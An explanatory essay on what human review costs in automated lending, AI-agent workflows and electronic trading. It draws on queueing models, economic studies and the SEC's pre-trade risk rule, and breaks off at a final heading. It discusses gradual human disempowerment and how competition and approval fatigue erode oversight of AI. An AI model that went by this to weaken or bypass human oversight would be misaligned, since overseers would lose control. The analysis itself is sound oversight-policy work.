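# What human review costs in competitive automated processes: trading, lending, content moderation and AI agents

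## Human decision points and the four costs they can carry

A human decision point is a place in an automated process where a person must approve, may veto, or can stop what a machine does. Banks have them in lending, trading firms in the systems that send orders to an exchange, online platforms in the removal of posts, and software companies in the work of AI agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps on their own). A decision point takes people's time and delays the process, and the people sometimes get it wrong, but it can also stop an expensive mistake. The size of these costs and benefits matters for AI safety because a firm that keeps people in control of its AI may lose business to rivals that don't.

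In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied a company in the Chinese province of Zhejiang that lends to small-business owners and has operated both with and without human sign-off. Owners apply through the company's app, its website or a branch, and a customer officer helps them collect the papers. An AI model then analyzes more than 20,000 variables and produces a report on whether to approve the loan, how much to lend, at what interest rate and for how long. From 2021 to mid-2023, the AI system decided every application alone. Since then, a loan officer has made the final decision after an online meeting with the applicant and the customer officer that typically lasts about 30 minutes.

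The company brought people back to approve more loans, not to catch bad ones. Chinese regulators had capped interest rates, so the company could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover the risk, and its model refused so many applicants that it held back growth. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that officers approved in 2024. Officers' departures from the AI's terms lowered profit by an average of about 0.5% of the amount lent, because a small number of loans turned out very badly. The median effect was about zero, and officers improved on the AI in 52% of loans.

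### The forms a decision point can take

The Zhejiang sign-off is a *blocking approval*, meaning that the process waits until a person has answered. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call this a gate and contrast it with a switch, which lets a person redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. If no reviewer is available, lending halts under a gate but continues under a switch. A borderline case is the veto window, in which the machine waits a fixed time and then proceeds unless someone objects. Baum and Laux class it as a switch because the action goes ahead if nobody responds. This matters a good deal for costs, because a veto window limits the delay, while a blocking approval can hold up the process indefinitely.

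A *stop switch* lets a person halt the machine entirely or for one class of cases. In normal operation it costs little beyond the wages of the person watching, and it helps only if that person notices trouble in time.

In *after-the-fact review*, a person checks, and can reverse, a decision that has already taken effect. For example, a borrower gets the money at once and a loan officer reads the file the following week. The review can save only what is still reversible. The Zhejiang lender's clients draw on their credit four times on average, so a later reviewer could stop a bad borrower from drawing again, though the money from the first drawing would be gone. A delay alone does not make a review after-the-fact. If a lender held each day's approvals for an evening check and released the money afterwards, the check would still be a live one, because it would happen before the decisions took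 effect.

A *preset limit* is a rule that people set in advance and a machine enforces without human approval, such as "no loan above 300,000 yuan". Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency braking, which happens too fast for anyone to intervene but which a person can shape beforehand by adjusting the trigger distance. They count this as human control only if people can review the results and revise the rule; otherwise, it is just a design choice.

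Organisations mix these forms. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives a radiology example in which a radiologist overrides a single AI reading, a governance committee restricts the AI to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead can suspend its use.

The cost of a preset limit in labour and delay gives a floor for the cost of a live decision on the same items. Somebody at the lender decided once that loans above 300,000 yuan were too risky, and the machine now applies that limit automatically. If the lender wanted an officer to judge each large loan instead, the machine would still have to spot and hold it, but the lender would also have to pay the officer and the applicant would have to wait. The live decision should therefore cost at least as much in labour and delay. This reasoning doesn't apply to wrongly blocked items, where the live decision may well cost less, because a fixed rule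 blocks every large loan, including good ones that a sensible officer would approve.

### Four costs and one offset

A hypothetical lender illustrates these costs. Its AI model approves 600 applications a month. Of these, 570 are good and earn $500 each, and 30 will default and lose $5,000 each. Without review, the lender makes $135,000 a month, or $225 per loan. It then adds a blocking approval. Its officers have a combined 280 hours a month for reviews, at $40 an hour, and spend half an hour on each application.

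*Reviewer labour* comes to 280 hours at $40, or $11,200. This is the easiest cost to measure, and it varies widely with what the reviewer does. The average officer in Zhejiang approved 792 loans in 2024, and the meetings for those approvals alone took nearly 400 hours. By contrast, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at a large German savings bank in which bankers rated ten loans in about ten minutes, each both before and after seeing an AI's risk assessment.

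*Latency* is the time a step adds between the start of an action and its effect. The invented lender's model takes a minute, but the officer's next free slot is tomorrow. The delay costs the lender nothing if every applicant is content to wait, but $5,000 if ten good borrowers take a rival's offer overnight.

*Lost throughput* is a fall in the number of items a process completes in a given time. At half an hour each, 280 hours of review cover 560 applications and leave 40 unreviewed. At an average of $225 each, the lender gives up $9,000 on those 40. A process can delay every item by a day and still complete as many each month if the reviewers keep up. The next section gives the formulas that connect delay and throughput.

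A *false veto* occurs when the reviewer blocks a good item. If the officers refuse ten borrowers who would have repaid, the lender loses another $5,000. This cost is hard to observe because nobody finds out whether a refused borrower would have repaid.

The four costs add up to $30,200. The benefit to weigh against them is the *prevented loss*, the expected damage avoided because a reviewer stops a bad item. If the officers catch eight of the 30 bad loans, they save $40,000 and the lender ends the month $9,800 ahead, but if they catch only six, it ends $200 behind. Whether the decision point pays for itself can therefore depend on two loans out of 560, which is a reason to distrust any account that gives only the costs.

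It is also a reason to ask whether the reviewers are really reviewing. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users of AI agents approve one prompt after another until they no longer look closely at what they are approving. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest kind of control, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when volume is high. A reviewer who approves everything prevents no losses but still draws a salary and keeps people waiting. The only saving is that such a reviewer makes no false vetoes.

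Human involvement can also earn money in ways other than catching errors. In the second stage of the German experiment, bank customers followed investment advice more closely when they learned that a banker had worked on it with an AI than when it came from the AI alone, especially for riskier loans. Yang and colleagues attributed this mostly to emotional trust and found no sign that customers thought the advice was better.

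### Why the size of the costs matters

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its own future without any AI system seizing power. On this account, economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well at present partly because they need people's work and cooperation. If AI becomes the more competitive choice for nearly every role, that dependence weakens, along with most of the influence people have. This could happen without anyone intending it, because each firm and government follows its own incentives.

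Much of the economic part of the argument rests on competition between firms. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and resource allocation. A company that insisted on strict human oversight would then probably be at a "significant competitive disadvantage", perhaps a fatal one. They think AI labour will probably be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for people to oversee closely. They add that financial markets might come to move too quickly for human participants, and that state institutions might come to bypass human input "as a source of error or delay". On cost, they point out that a human expert takes years to train while a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, and that employing people involves minimum wages, social security contributions and income tax.

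The paper does not estimate what oversight costs a firm, in money or in time. It proposes indicators to track, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the scale of unsupervised AI spending, but these would measure how far the process had gone, not its causes. *Gradual disempowerment concrete research projects*, a later post by one of the paper's co-authors, lists choosing and measuring indicators among the projects still to be done. The post also warns against reading the paper as a claim only about competition, since some of the patterns the paper describes could arise without competition. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual accounts of this kind leave their mechanisms underdeveloped in the domains they add to the debate.

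Competition will remove a human decision point only if the point's four costs exceed the losses it prevents for the firm that pays for it. The hypothetical lender whose officers catch eight bad loans has no reason to drop them, and a rival that drops its own will do worse. The argument applies where review is slow and errors are rare, or where the damage from errors falls on someone else. Law can keep human review in place, but only up to a point. Kulveit and colleagues propose rules requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but concede that the more value such a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it.

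The same goes for technical safeguards such as *oversight-preserving AI*, which is an AI system that keeps a human decision point in place even where the firm using it would rather drop it. One example is a lending model that will not release funds until an officer has signed, whatever the lender's settings. A firm that buys such a system accepts a *competitive penalty*, meaning the profit or market share it loses to rivals that have no such decision point. Many firms might tolerate a penalty of a fraction of a percent, but at 20% they would probably buy a different system.

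### Three comparisons that look alike

Plenty of studies set people against machines, and it is easy to take the wrong number from them.

Some decision points use a human instead of a machine. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) reports an experiment at a large American car-loan company that randomly assigned about two million applications to either human underwriters or an automated system. The machine's loans were 10.2% more profitable. This result measures the effect of replacing underwriters. It doesn't show what a human sign-off would cost, because nobody checked the machine's decisions in either group.

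Other studies test a *human added to a machine* by comparing an automated process with and without a person who can change the outcome. Only this comparison directly measures what a decision point costs. The German bank experiment made this comparison by giving bankers the final say over AI advice. Their recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's own. That difference could be chance, but with only 27 bankers the experiment could easily have missed a modest real effect. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) came close to the same comparison by giving a random half of a group of lenders a slider to adjust a machine's credit score.

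The Zhejiang figure of −0.5% also belongs here, but it covers only profit on approved loans. It leaves out the officers' pay, as well as good borrowers whom an officer turned away or who gave up waiting. Chen and colleagues also had to estimate what the AI's terms would have earned, because the company lent on the officers' terms.

A third group of studies compares one form of review with another. In *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026), the information-systems researcher Tian Lu describes a field experiment in which some loan evaluators could see the main reasons behind an algorithm's recommendation and others could not. Those who saw the reasons did not overrule the algorithm much more often, but they chose better which recommendations to overrule. They wrongly rejected fewer qualified borrowers, without a significant rise in risky approvals. This result is useful to a lender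 that has already decided to keep its reviewers, but it doesn't help a lender decide whether to keep them.

Few studies of people working with AI also test the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, and only 171 of those results included such a test. The rest show how much AI helps a person, but not whether the person improves on the AI alone. People with AI did better than people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. Where the AI was also tested alone, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35 standard deviations. These experiments cover many kinds of joint work besides sign-offs, so the figure is at best a rough guide to how an approval step affects quality.

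The average also combines gains and losses. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier analysis of mostly older AI systems, found that human-AI pairs gained when the human was the stronger partner and lost when the AI was. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) puts the gain at 0.46 and the loss at 0.54. As models improve, the AI will presumably be the stronger partner on more tasks, and on those tasks a reviewer can make the results worse in addition to adding wages and delay.

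## How a review step limits the speed and volume of a process

The hypothetical lender gave up 40 loans a month because its officers ran out of hours. The same limit applies to any process in which a person must approve every item. Take an AI agent that drafts answers to customers' refund requests, one every 40 seconds, and a reviewer who needs two minutes to check each draft before it goes out. The reviewers' capacity, meaning the number of items they can check in a given period, is

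capacity = *c* × *H* / *τ*

where *c* is the number of reviewers, *H* is the hours each of them works in the period, and *τ* is the hours each item takes. One reviewer can check 30 drafts an hour. The agent can write 90, but only 30 go out.

If the agent keeps writing, the backlog grows by 60 drafts an hour. After an eight-hour day, the reviewer has 480 unread drafts, or two more days of work. *AI Space Physics* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, expresses this as *B*ₜ₊₁ = max(0, *B*ₜ + *A*ₜ − *R*), where *B*ₜ is the backlog at step *t*, *A*ₜ is the number of new items and *R* is the number that reviewers can handle per step. If *A*ₜ exceeds *R* on average, the delay grows without limit. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes capping reviewers' workload to keep review careful, but notes that the backlog can still grow forever.

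*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists three remedies for an overloaded review team: adding delay, pausing low-priority agents, or adding reviewers. The first increases latency, the second reduces throughput, and the third raises labour costs.

### How long an item waits

*Utilisation*, *ρ* = *λ* / (*cμ*), is the share of the reviewers' time spent on reviews. Here *λ* is the number of items arriving per hour, and *μ* = 1/*τ* is the number of items each reviewer can check per hour (30 in the example). Below 100% utilisation, the backlog does not grow indefinitely, but items still wait because they arrive unevenly and some reviews take longer than others.

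*Little's law* relates the number of items in a review system to the delay by the formula *L* = *λW*, where *L* is the average number of items waiting or under review, *λ* is the average arrival rate, and *W* is the average time an item spends in the system. If 24 drafts arrive per hour and each spends ten minutes in the system, it holds four drafts on average. The law applies to almost any stable queue, so a manager can estimate the average delay by dividing the average number of items in the system by the arrival rate.

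To predict the delay in advance takes more assumptions. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model human review of AI drafts as a queue in front of a single team. If drafts arrive independently at random, the average wait before a review begins is

*W*q = *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *v*)/2 × *τ*

where *v* measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). It is 0 if every review takes exactly two minutes. In the simplest textbook queue, where most reviews are short and a few are long, it is 1 and the middle term drops out. The first term does most of the damage, because it shoots up as *ρ* approaches 100%.

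One reviewer could not keep up with the agent's full output, so suppose the firm sends only some drafts for review. The table uses the textbook case and the $40 hourly wage from the lending example.

| Utilisation | Drafts per reviewer per hour | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, four reviewers sharing one queue | Reviewer pay per draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 2 minutes | 10 seconds | $2.67 |
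| 80% | 24 | 8 minutes | 1.5 minutes | $1.67 |
| 95% | 28.5 | 38 minutes | 9 minutes | $1.40 |

With one reviewer, raising utilisation from 80% to 95% saves 26 cents a draft but adds half an hour of waiting. A firm that wants quick approvals has to pay reviewers to be idle some of the time.

Now suppose the agent doubles its speed and the firm still sends the same fraction of drafts for review. A reviewer who was busy 40% of the time is now busy 80%, and the average wait rises from 80 seconds to eight minutes. If the reviewer was already busy 50% of the time, that rises to 100% and the wait grows without limit.

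For several reviewers sharing one queue, *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for controlling AI agents, calculates the average wait with the standard formula *W*q = *P* / (*cμ* − *λ*). Here *c* is the number of reviewers, *λ* is the number of items arriving per hour, *μ* is the number each reviewer can check per hour, and *P* is the probability that a new item finds every reviewer busy. *P* equals *X* / (*S* + *X*), where *X* = (*a*ᶜ/*c*!) / (1 − *ρ*), *a* = *λ*/*μ*, *ρ* = *a*/*c* is the share of time reviewers are busy, and *S* is the sum of *a*ᵏ/*k*! for *k* from 0 to *c* − 1. If 90 drafts an hour go to four reviewers who can each check 30, *a* is 3, *X* is 13.5 and *S* is 13, so *P* is 51% and the average wait is about a minute. With a single reviewer who was equally busy (75%), the average wait would be six minutes. If the agent doubles its speed, the four reviewers fall behind by 60 drafts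 an hour. Eight reviewers would bring utilisation back to 75% and cut the wait to about 21 seconds, so a large firm needs fewer reviewers per draft than a small one to keep delays equally short.

*SARC* compares the wait for review with the time in which an action can still be undone. In its worked example, an agent must get approval for any purchase order of €50,000 or more, and the system refuses the order if nobody answers within ten minutes. With a single reviewer who is busy 80% of the time, an order takes ten minutes on average, eight of waiting and two of checking. In a textbook queueing model, about 37% of orders take longer than ten minutes, and the system would refuse them all, so the delay would cause false vetoes of good orders. The real figure would be somewhat lower, since each refusal shortens the queue.

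### Bursts, rework and tired reviewers

Work often arrives in bursts, for example around deadlines or product releases. Kingman's formula, a common approximation, accounts for this by replacing the 1 in (1 + *v*)/2 with a measure of how unevenly items arrive. The measure is 0 for evenly spaced arrivals and 1 for purely random ones. At a value of 4, the eight-minute wait at 80% utilisation becomes 20 minutes. If drafts arrive at even intervals, the wait falls to about four minutes.

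Errors that the reviewer misses can also create extra work later. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's numerical examples, a person needs an hour to do a task alone. With AI, a person spends half an hour checking a draft, but 15% of drafts later need a long repair, so the average is 0.85 hours per task. This saves 15% of people's time, but the occasional long repairs delay the tasks queued behind them. As a result, the average wait is longer with AI unless the team would have been busy more than about 76% of the time without it.

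Bartolucci and Vivo's model also predicts that busy reviewers will check less. A reviewer glances at a draft, estimates the probability that it contains an error, and reads it properly only if that probability exceeds *θ*/(*κD*), where *θ* is the cost of holding up the rest of the queue, *κ* is how quickly reviewing finds errors, and *D* is the damage from a missed error. When they made risky drafts more common in a simulated workflow, the queue got longer and the threshold rose from 11% to 33%. A reviewer would therefore read a draft with a 20% chance of error before the change but pass it unread afterwards. The result is theoretical, but I think the behaviour it describes is a sensible response to a long queue.

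Approval fatigue is a further problem that the formulas don't include. A reviewer who starts skimming may clear 60 drafts an hour, which makes utilisation look better while more errors get through. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore recommends slipping known errors into the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### Why a faster machine makes review more expensive

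Suppose the agent must wait for each approval before it starts the next draft. Each draft then takes 160 seconds, 40 for writing and 120 for review, and the firm completes 22.5 an hour. Review accounts for 75% of the time. If the agent writes twice as fast, each draft takes 140 seconds, output rises by only 14%, to 25.7 an hour, and review accounts for 86% of the time.

*Amdahl's law*, which comes from computing, gives the general rule:

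*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

*S* is the speedup of the whole process, *p* is the fraction of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and *N* is how many times faster that part gets. In the example *p* is 0.25, so even an infinitely fast agent would raise output by only a third, to the reviewer's 30 drafts an hour. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, applies the law to chip design. If generating a design is a fifth of the work, making that step 20 times faster speeds up the whole job by a factor of only 1.235. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses the same formula with human thinking as the part that doesn't speed up. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tested the law on teams of AI agents and found that their speedups stayed below its limit even on tasks that divide cleanly. That experiment measured the division of work among agents, not human review.

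A rival that uses the same agent without review completes 90 drafts an hour, four times as many as the firm with a reviewer. If the agent becomes twice as fast, the rival completes seven times as many, and if a draft takes four seconds, 31 times as many. The gap widens even though the reviewer works at the same speed. The firm can match the rival's volume by running more agents and hiring more reviewers, which costs at least $1.33 in wages per draft. That amount doesn't rise with the agent's speed, but it becomes a larger share of the cost of a draft as computing gets cheaper.

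Amdahl's law assumes that the steps happen one after another, but Wang warns that real workflows overlap. If the agent writes the next draft while the reviewer reads the last one, output rises from 22.5 to 30 drafts an hour. A faster agent wouldn't raise output further, because the reviewer can read only 30 an hour.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person. Each agent lacks a piece of information and can search for it, ask the person, or do other work that doesn't need it. The person is only sometimes available and answers at most one question per period. An agent with other work to do can benefit from asking early, since the answer may arrive before the agent needs it. The best question to answer first depends on all the questions waiting, so ranking each one separately doesn't give the best order. Across 864 simulated cases, a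 scheduling method that estimates how pairs of tasks delay each other cut total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules. The savings may well be smaller for approvals, because an agent can sometimes find a missing fact in old records and withdraw its question, but it can't get approval that way.

### Economic models of the slowest step

Economists have built similar limits into models of whole firms and economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production as a set of tasks that are all essential, or "weak links". With two tasks, a simple version of their formula is

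*Y* = (*Y*₁^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + *Y*₂^((*σ*−1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

where *Y* is total output, *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ are the outputs of the tasks, and *σ* measures how easily more of one makes up for less of the other. They assume that *σ* is below one, in which case even infinite output of one task leaves the total finite. The refund example fits this formula. With *Y*₁ = 90 drafts written and *Y*₂ = 30 reviewed, a *σ* of 0.5 gives 22.5 an hour, the same as when the agent waits for each approval. As *σ* approaches zero the result approaches 30, the same as when writing and review overlap.

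Jones and Tonetti calibrate the full model to American data since 1950. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. If law or technical design kept human review in place across many essential tasks, that point would presumably be postponed for as long as the review lasted. The dates deserve little weight, because Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by querying ChatGPT and call the numbers preliminary. Their conclusion is also contested. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which reviews this literature, cites a 2026 model by Davidson and co-authors in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

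Weak links affect the benefits of review as well as its costs. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that damage to a single link can be very costly when everything else depends on it. A reviewer who prevents such damage is worth more than the value of the item reviewed would suggest.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) treats quality as the limit. The qualities of the tasks are multiplied together, so one badly done task spoils the product. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks that machines haven't taken over, so automating one task frees time to do the others better. Workers' income can therefore rise under partial automation, because the remaining human tasks become more valuable. For a reviewer, this holds only if the firm lets the freed time go into checking more carefully instead of checking more items.

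Firms can also check less often. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model work as a sequence of steps, where AI can do several in a row and a person checks only the last. They assume that checking the end of a chain takes no more effort than checking a single step. Suppose a refund case has three steps, each taking the agent 40 seconds, and each check takes 120 seconds. The case takes 480 seconds if every step is checked and 240 if only the last one is. The chain fails more often, because one bad step means redoing all three. But if each step succeeds with probability *q* and the reviewer catches every failure, the average times are 480/*q* and 240/*q*³, so the chain is faster whenever *q* is above about 71%. Better AI therefore gives firms a reason to remove intermediate checks even if they keep the final one. Removing them is risky where an early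 step has effects outside the firm, such as sending money, because the final check comes too late to stop them.

Demirer and colleagues also used data on occupations and on the use of Anthropic's models to study which steps AI carries out in practice. Steps done by AI cluster together more than they would by chance, and among similar steps, those next to other AI steps are more likely to be done by AI. This fits the model but doesn't show that firms were trying to avoid the cost of checking.

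In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) assume that the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of verifying the result can fall. The range of work that agents can do then grows faster than the range that people can afford to check. Firms find it profitable to deploy agents without checking their work, because they keep the gains while others bear much of the risk.

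The argument depends heavily on verification staying expensive. The gap might close if AI could do most of the checking reliably, but Catalini and colleagues think using AI to verify AI creates false confidence because the systems share blind spots. They also expect experienced reviewers to become scarcer, since firms are automating the junior jobs where people learn to judge the work. In the queue formulas, *c* would then fall while *λ* rises.

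## What automatic pre-trade checks cost in electronic trading

In electronic trading, firms rely on preset limits because people can't review orders fast enough. A trading program can send more than 1,000 orders a second, so if a person took two seconds to approve each one, the firm would need more than 2,000 people. Since 2011, American brokers have had to run orders through automatic checks before sending them to an exchange. These checks slow each order slightly, and traders compete over millionths of a second, so the checks are a good test of how much a small delay costs and who pays.

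### What happens to an order

The requirement comes from Rule 15c3-5, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010) adopted in November 2010. The rule covers any broker that can trade directly on an exchange, whether for customers or for itself.

When a hedge fund's program tells its broker to buy 5,000 shares at $40, the broker's system adds this $200,000 to the fund's other orders and rejects the order if the total exceeds the fund's credit limit. When the broker trades for itself, the system applies a limit on the broker's own capital instead. The system also checks for signs of a mistake, such as a price far from the current quote, an unusual size, or several identical orders in quick succession. One example from the SEC is an order for 2 shares at $2,000 from someone who wanted 2,000 shares at $2. The system also enforces legal restrictions, such as trading halts. An order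 that passes goes to the exchange, and the broker's surveillance staff receive a report immediately after it trades.

Staff at the broker set each customer's limits in advance, which the SEC expected to take about ten hours per broker at the start. The broker must review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify it. The broker, not the customer, must control the limits and be able to change them during trading. The checks therefore meet Baum and Laux's condition for counting a preset limit as human control.

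Like other preset limits, the checks can block good orders. A broker may divide a customer's $1 million credit limit equally among five exchanges, but it can't then use credit left on the others to raise the $200,000 limit on one exchange. The checks would block a $300,000 order on one exchange even if the customer had no other orders. The credit test also counts orders that haven't traded yet, since a fast program can build up a large exposure before anyone sees the first trades. Some strategies place many orders that never trade, so the SEC lets brokers discount unfilled orders according to how likely they are to trade.

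### The "naked access" that the rule ended

Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's identification code without routing them through the broker's systems. Traders called this "naked" or "unfiltered" access when the orders went through no checks. The broker was legally responsible for every order but might not learn of a problem until after the trades had happened.

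Customers liked the arrangement because it was fast. It could also save them money, because exchanges gave volume discounts and several customers could pool their orders under one broker's code. It is uncertain how much of the trading volume in US stocks came through naked access. The SEC cited an estimate of 38%, while the broker Lime Brokerage gave a range of 10% to 38%.

The SEC illustrated the danger with a program that malfunctions and sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Serious errors had already occurred. In September 2008, a flood of mistaken orders from one firm briefly cut Google's share price by as much as 93%. A year later, the broker Southwest Securities announced a $6.3 million quarterly loss after a firm trading through it went far over its credit limits. The SEC described the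 benefits of preventing such events but didn't estimate their dollar value. Knight Capital and Citigroup both suffered large losses of this kind after the rule took effect, as the next section describes.

The SEC also made an argument about competition much like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Some brokers had refused to offer naked access because they thought it was too risky. Without a rule, the SEC warned, "competitive and economic pressures" could force them to offer it anyway. A broker that kept its checks would lose customers to faster rivals, while much of the damage from a runaway program would fall on others in the market. The SEC therefore required every broker to have the checks.

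### What brokers pay

In 2010, the SEC estimated that the rule would cost the average broker about $83,000 to set up and $82,000 a year to run. Across 1,375 brokers, that came to $114 million up front and $113 million a year. Building a system from scratch would cost about $270,000 in staff time and equipment, while upgrading an existing one would cost about $40,000.

Several firms told the SEC that these figures were much too low. One expected to pay $500,000 to $1 million a year for technology alone, and another more than $2 million. The SEC kept its estimates, reasoning that most brokers already had similar checks and would need few changes. Both sides may have been right, since the SEC was estimating an average across all brokers and the firms were presumably estimating their own costs, though the firms also had an interest in making the rule sound expensive.

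In a more recent notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, the SEC counts 500 affected brokers. It expects each to spend 160 hours a year on compliance, at about $448 an hour, plus $20,500 on hardware and software. That is about $92,000 per broker and $46 million in total. The $20,500 matches the SEC's 2010 estimate of ongoing hardware and software costs, so the SEC probably reused it instead of measuring the costs again.

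These costs are tiny per order. A broker that handles a million orders a day, 250 days a year, would pay about 0.04 cents for each. A person paid $40 an hour who spent two seconds on each order would cost 2.2 cents, or 60 times as much. Even if the broker's costs were actually $2 million a year, the checks would cost less than half as much per order as the person.

The official figures leave out losses from delay and from good orders that the checks reject. Around 2010, large brokers claimed that their checks added two to three microseconds (millionths of a second) to an order. Later claims for checks on specialised chips were below half a microsecond. These are firms' claims about their own systems and probably describe good conditions. They also cover only the check, while a customer who gives up naked access may have to send orders by a longer route. WatersTechnology's *Aite* cites research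 that put the average delay on a typical connection through a broker at 4 to 8 milliseconds, more than a thousand times the delay brokers claimed for their checks.

### Races won by millionths of a second

A few microseconds matter because traders race to respond when public news changes the value of a share. Suppose a trading firm has offered to sell a share at £10.00, and a price movement elsewhere shows that it is now worth £10.01. The firm will try to cancel its offer while others try to buy at the old price, and whoever reaches the exchange first succeeds. Economists call this *latency arbitrage* because the profit comes from speed rather than better information.

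Ordinary market data show only the winner of such a race. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) instead uses records of every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. Britain's financial regulator obtained the records, which contain about 2.2 billion messages and cover the 350 largest UK-listed companies on 43 trading days in autumn 2015.

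Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two traders acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second trader could not have been reacting to the first. The limit was the time the exchange took to answer the first message, typically about 150 microseconds, plus the fastest reaction they saw from any trader's machine, 29 microseconds. In their main analysis, they capped this total at 500 microseconds.

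By this definition, the average FTSE 100 share had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner's most common margin over the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds, but the median was 46 and the mean 79. In half of the races, the winner could therefore have been more than 40 microseconds slower and still have won. About 4% of races were so close that the exchange's own equipment decided them, because the winning message arrived after the losing one but got through the exchange's systems faster.

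Races took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day for the average FTSE 100 share but accounted for about 22% of its trading volume. A typical prize was about £2, and the winner lost money in roughly a fifth of races, judged by the price one second later. But races were so frequent that Aquilina and colleagues estimated the total at about £60 million a year in the UK and $5 billion in share markets worldwide. The global figure is an extrapolation, and other reasonable definitions of a race put it between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion.

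Six firms won 82% of the races, and the same six were the losers in 87%, so they were mostly racing one another. Other firms were usually too slow to compete. Traders trying to take an outdated price won about 90% of the races, and traders trying to cancel their offers won the rest. The six firms did most of the taking, often from slower firms' outdated offers.

Speed is also profitable more generally. Aquilina and colleagues cite Baron and co-authors (2019), who found in Swedish data that relatively faster high-frequency trading firms earned significantly greater profits. Because the advantage depends on relative speed, no firm gains or loses if all of them become 10 microseconds faster or slower.

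The London data are more than ten years old, and winning margins may well be smaller today. Aquilina and colleagues noted in 2021 that traders had begun to measure their speed in billionths of a second.

### What happened when the checks became compulsory

The rule took effect in two stages. On the day of the first deadline, in July 2011, A-Team Insight's *Not Much Ado About …* reported that checks on individual orders now applied and that brokers had until November to comply with the parts on aggregated risk.

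Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Unfiltered market access and liquidity*, used the second deadline, 30 November 2011, as a natural experiment. From then on, brokers had to check clients' orders against credit and capital limits before sending them to a market. The study covered 120 US shares, divided equally among large, medium and small companies, and compared the two months before the deadline with the two months after. It adjusted for differences in share prices and volatility and for any steady trend over the period.

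The *Internet Appendix to "Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity"* reports that the number of quotes fell by about 24% and the number of trades by 15%. Traders also reacted more slowly to new quotes. The share of trades that took up a new quote within about 200 microseconds fell by 2.1 percentage points, while the share that took more than 900 microseconds rose by 2.5 points. A delay of two or three microseconds could hardly have caused that shift by itself, so some customers probably had to use slower routes, and some of the fastest traders probably left. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that the checks slowed orders and forced some strategies that depended on speed out of the market.

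Yet trading became cheaper. The usual measure of trading cost is the *effective spread*, which compares the price a trader gets with the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell. It fell by 0.004% of the share price, from an average of around 0.067%, a saving of about 6%, or 40 cents on $10,000 of shares.

This happened because firms posting offers had more time to update them. A firm loses money when someone buys from it just before the price rises, and it has to set wider spreads to make up for those losses. After November 2011, the average price movement against these firms in the five seconds after a trade fell by 0.005% of the share price, or about a seventh. The amount the firms kept after allowing for these movements didn't change measurably, so the whole gain went to the people trading with them. The delay probably helped partly because cancelling an offer adds no financial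 exposure, so there is little reason for a credit check to hold up a cancellation.

Differences before and after a rule takes effect can have other causes. Markets became calmer over these months, for example, and calm markets are cheaper to trade in. The study adjusted for volatility and ran several further tests. Price movements didn't change significantly around the same date a year later, which makes a year-end effect unlikely. Trades in medium and small US companies also fell by about 16% relative to Canadian companies of similar size that the rule didn't cover. Spreads narrowed in both countries, but more in the United States.

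However, price movements against the firms posting offers did not fall in July 2011, when the checks on individual orders began. Perhaps naked access remained worthwhile until brokers also had to apply the credit and capital tests. The evidence for lower trading costs therefore comes mainly from a single date, though the comparisons with Canada and with the following year make it fairly convincing.

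### Private losses and the market's gain

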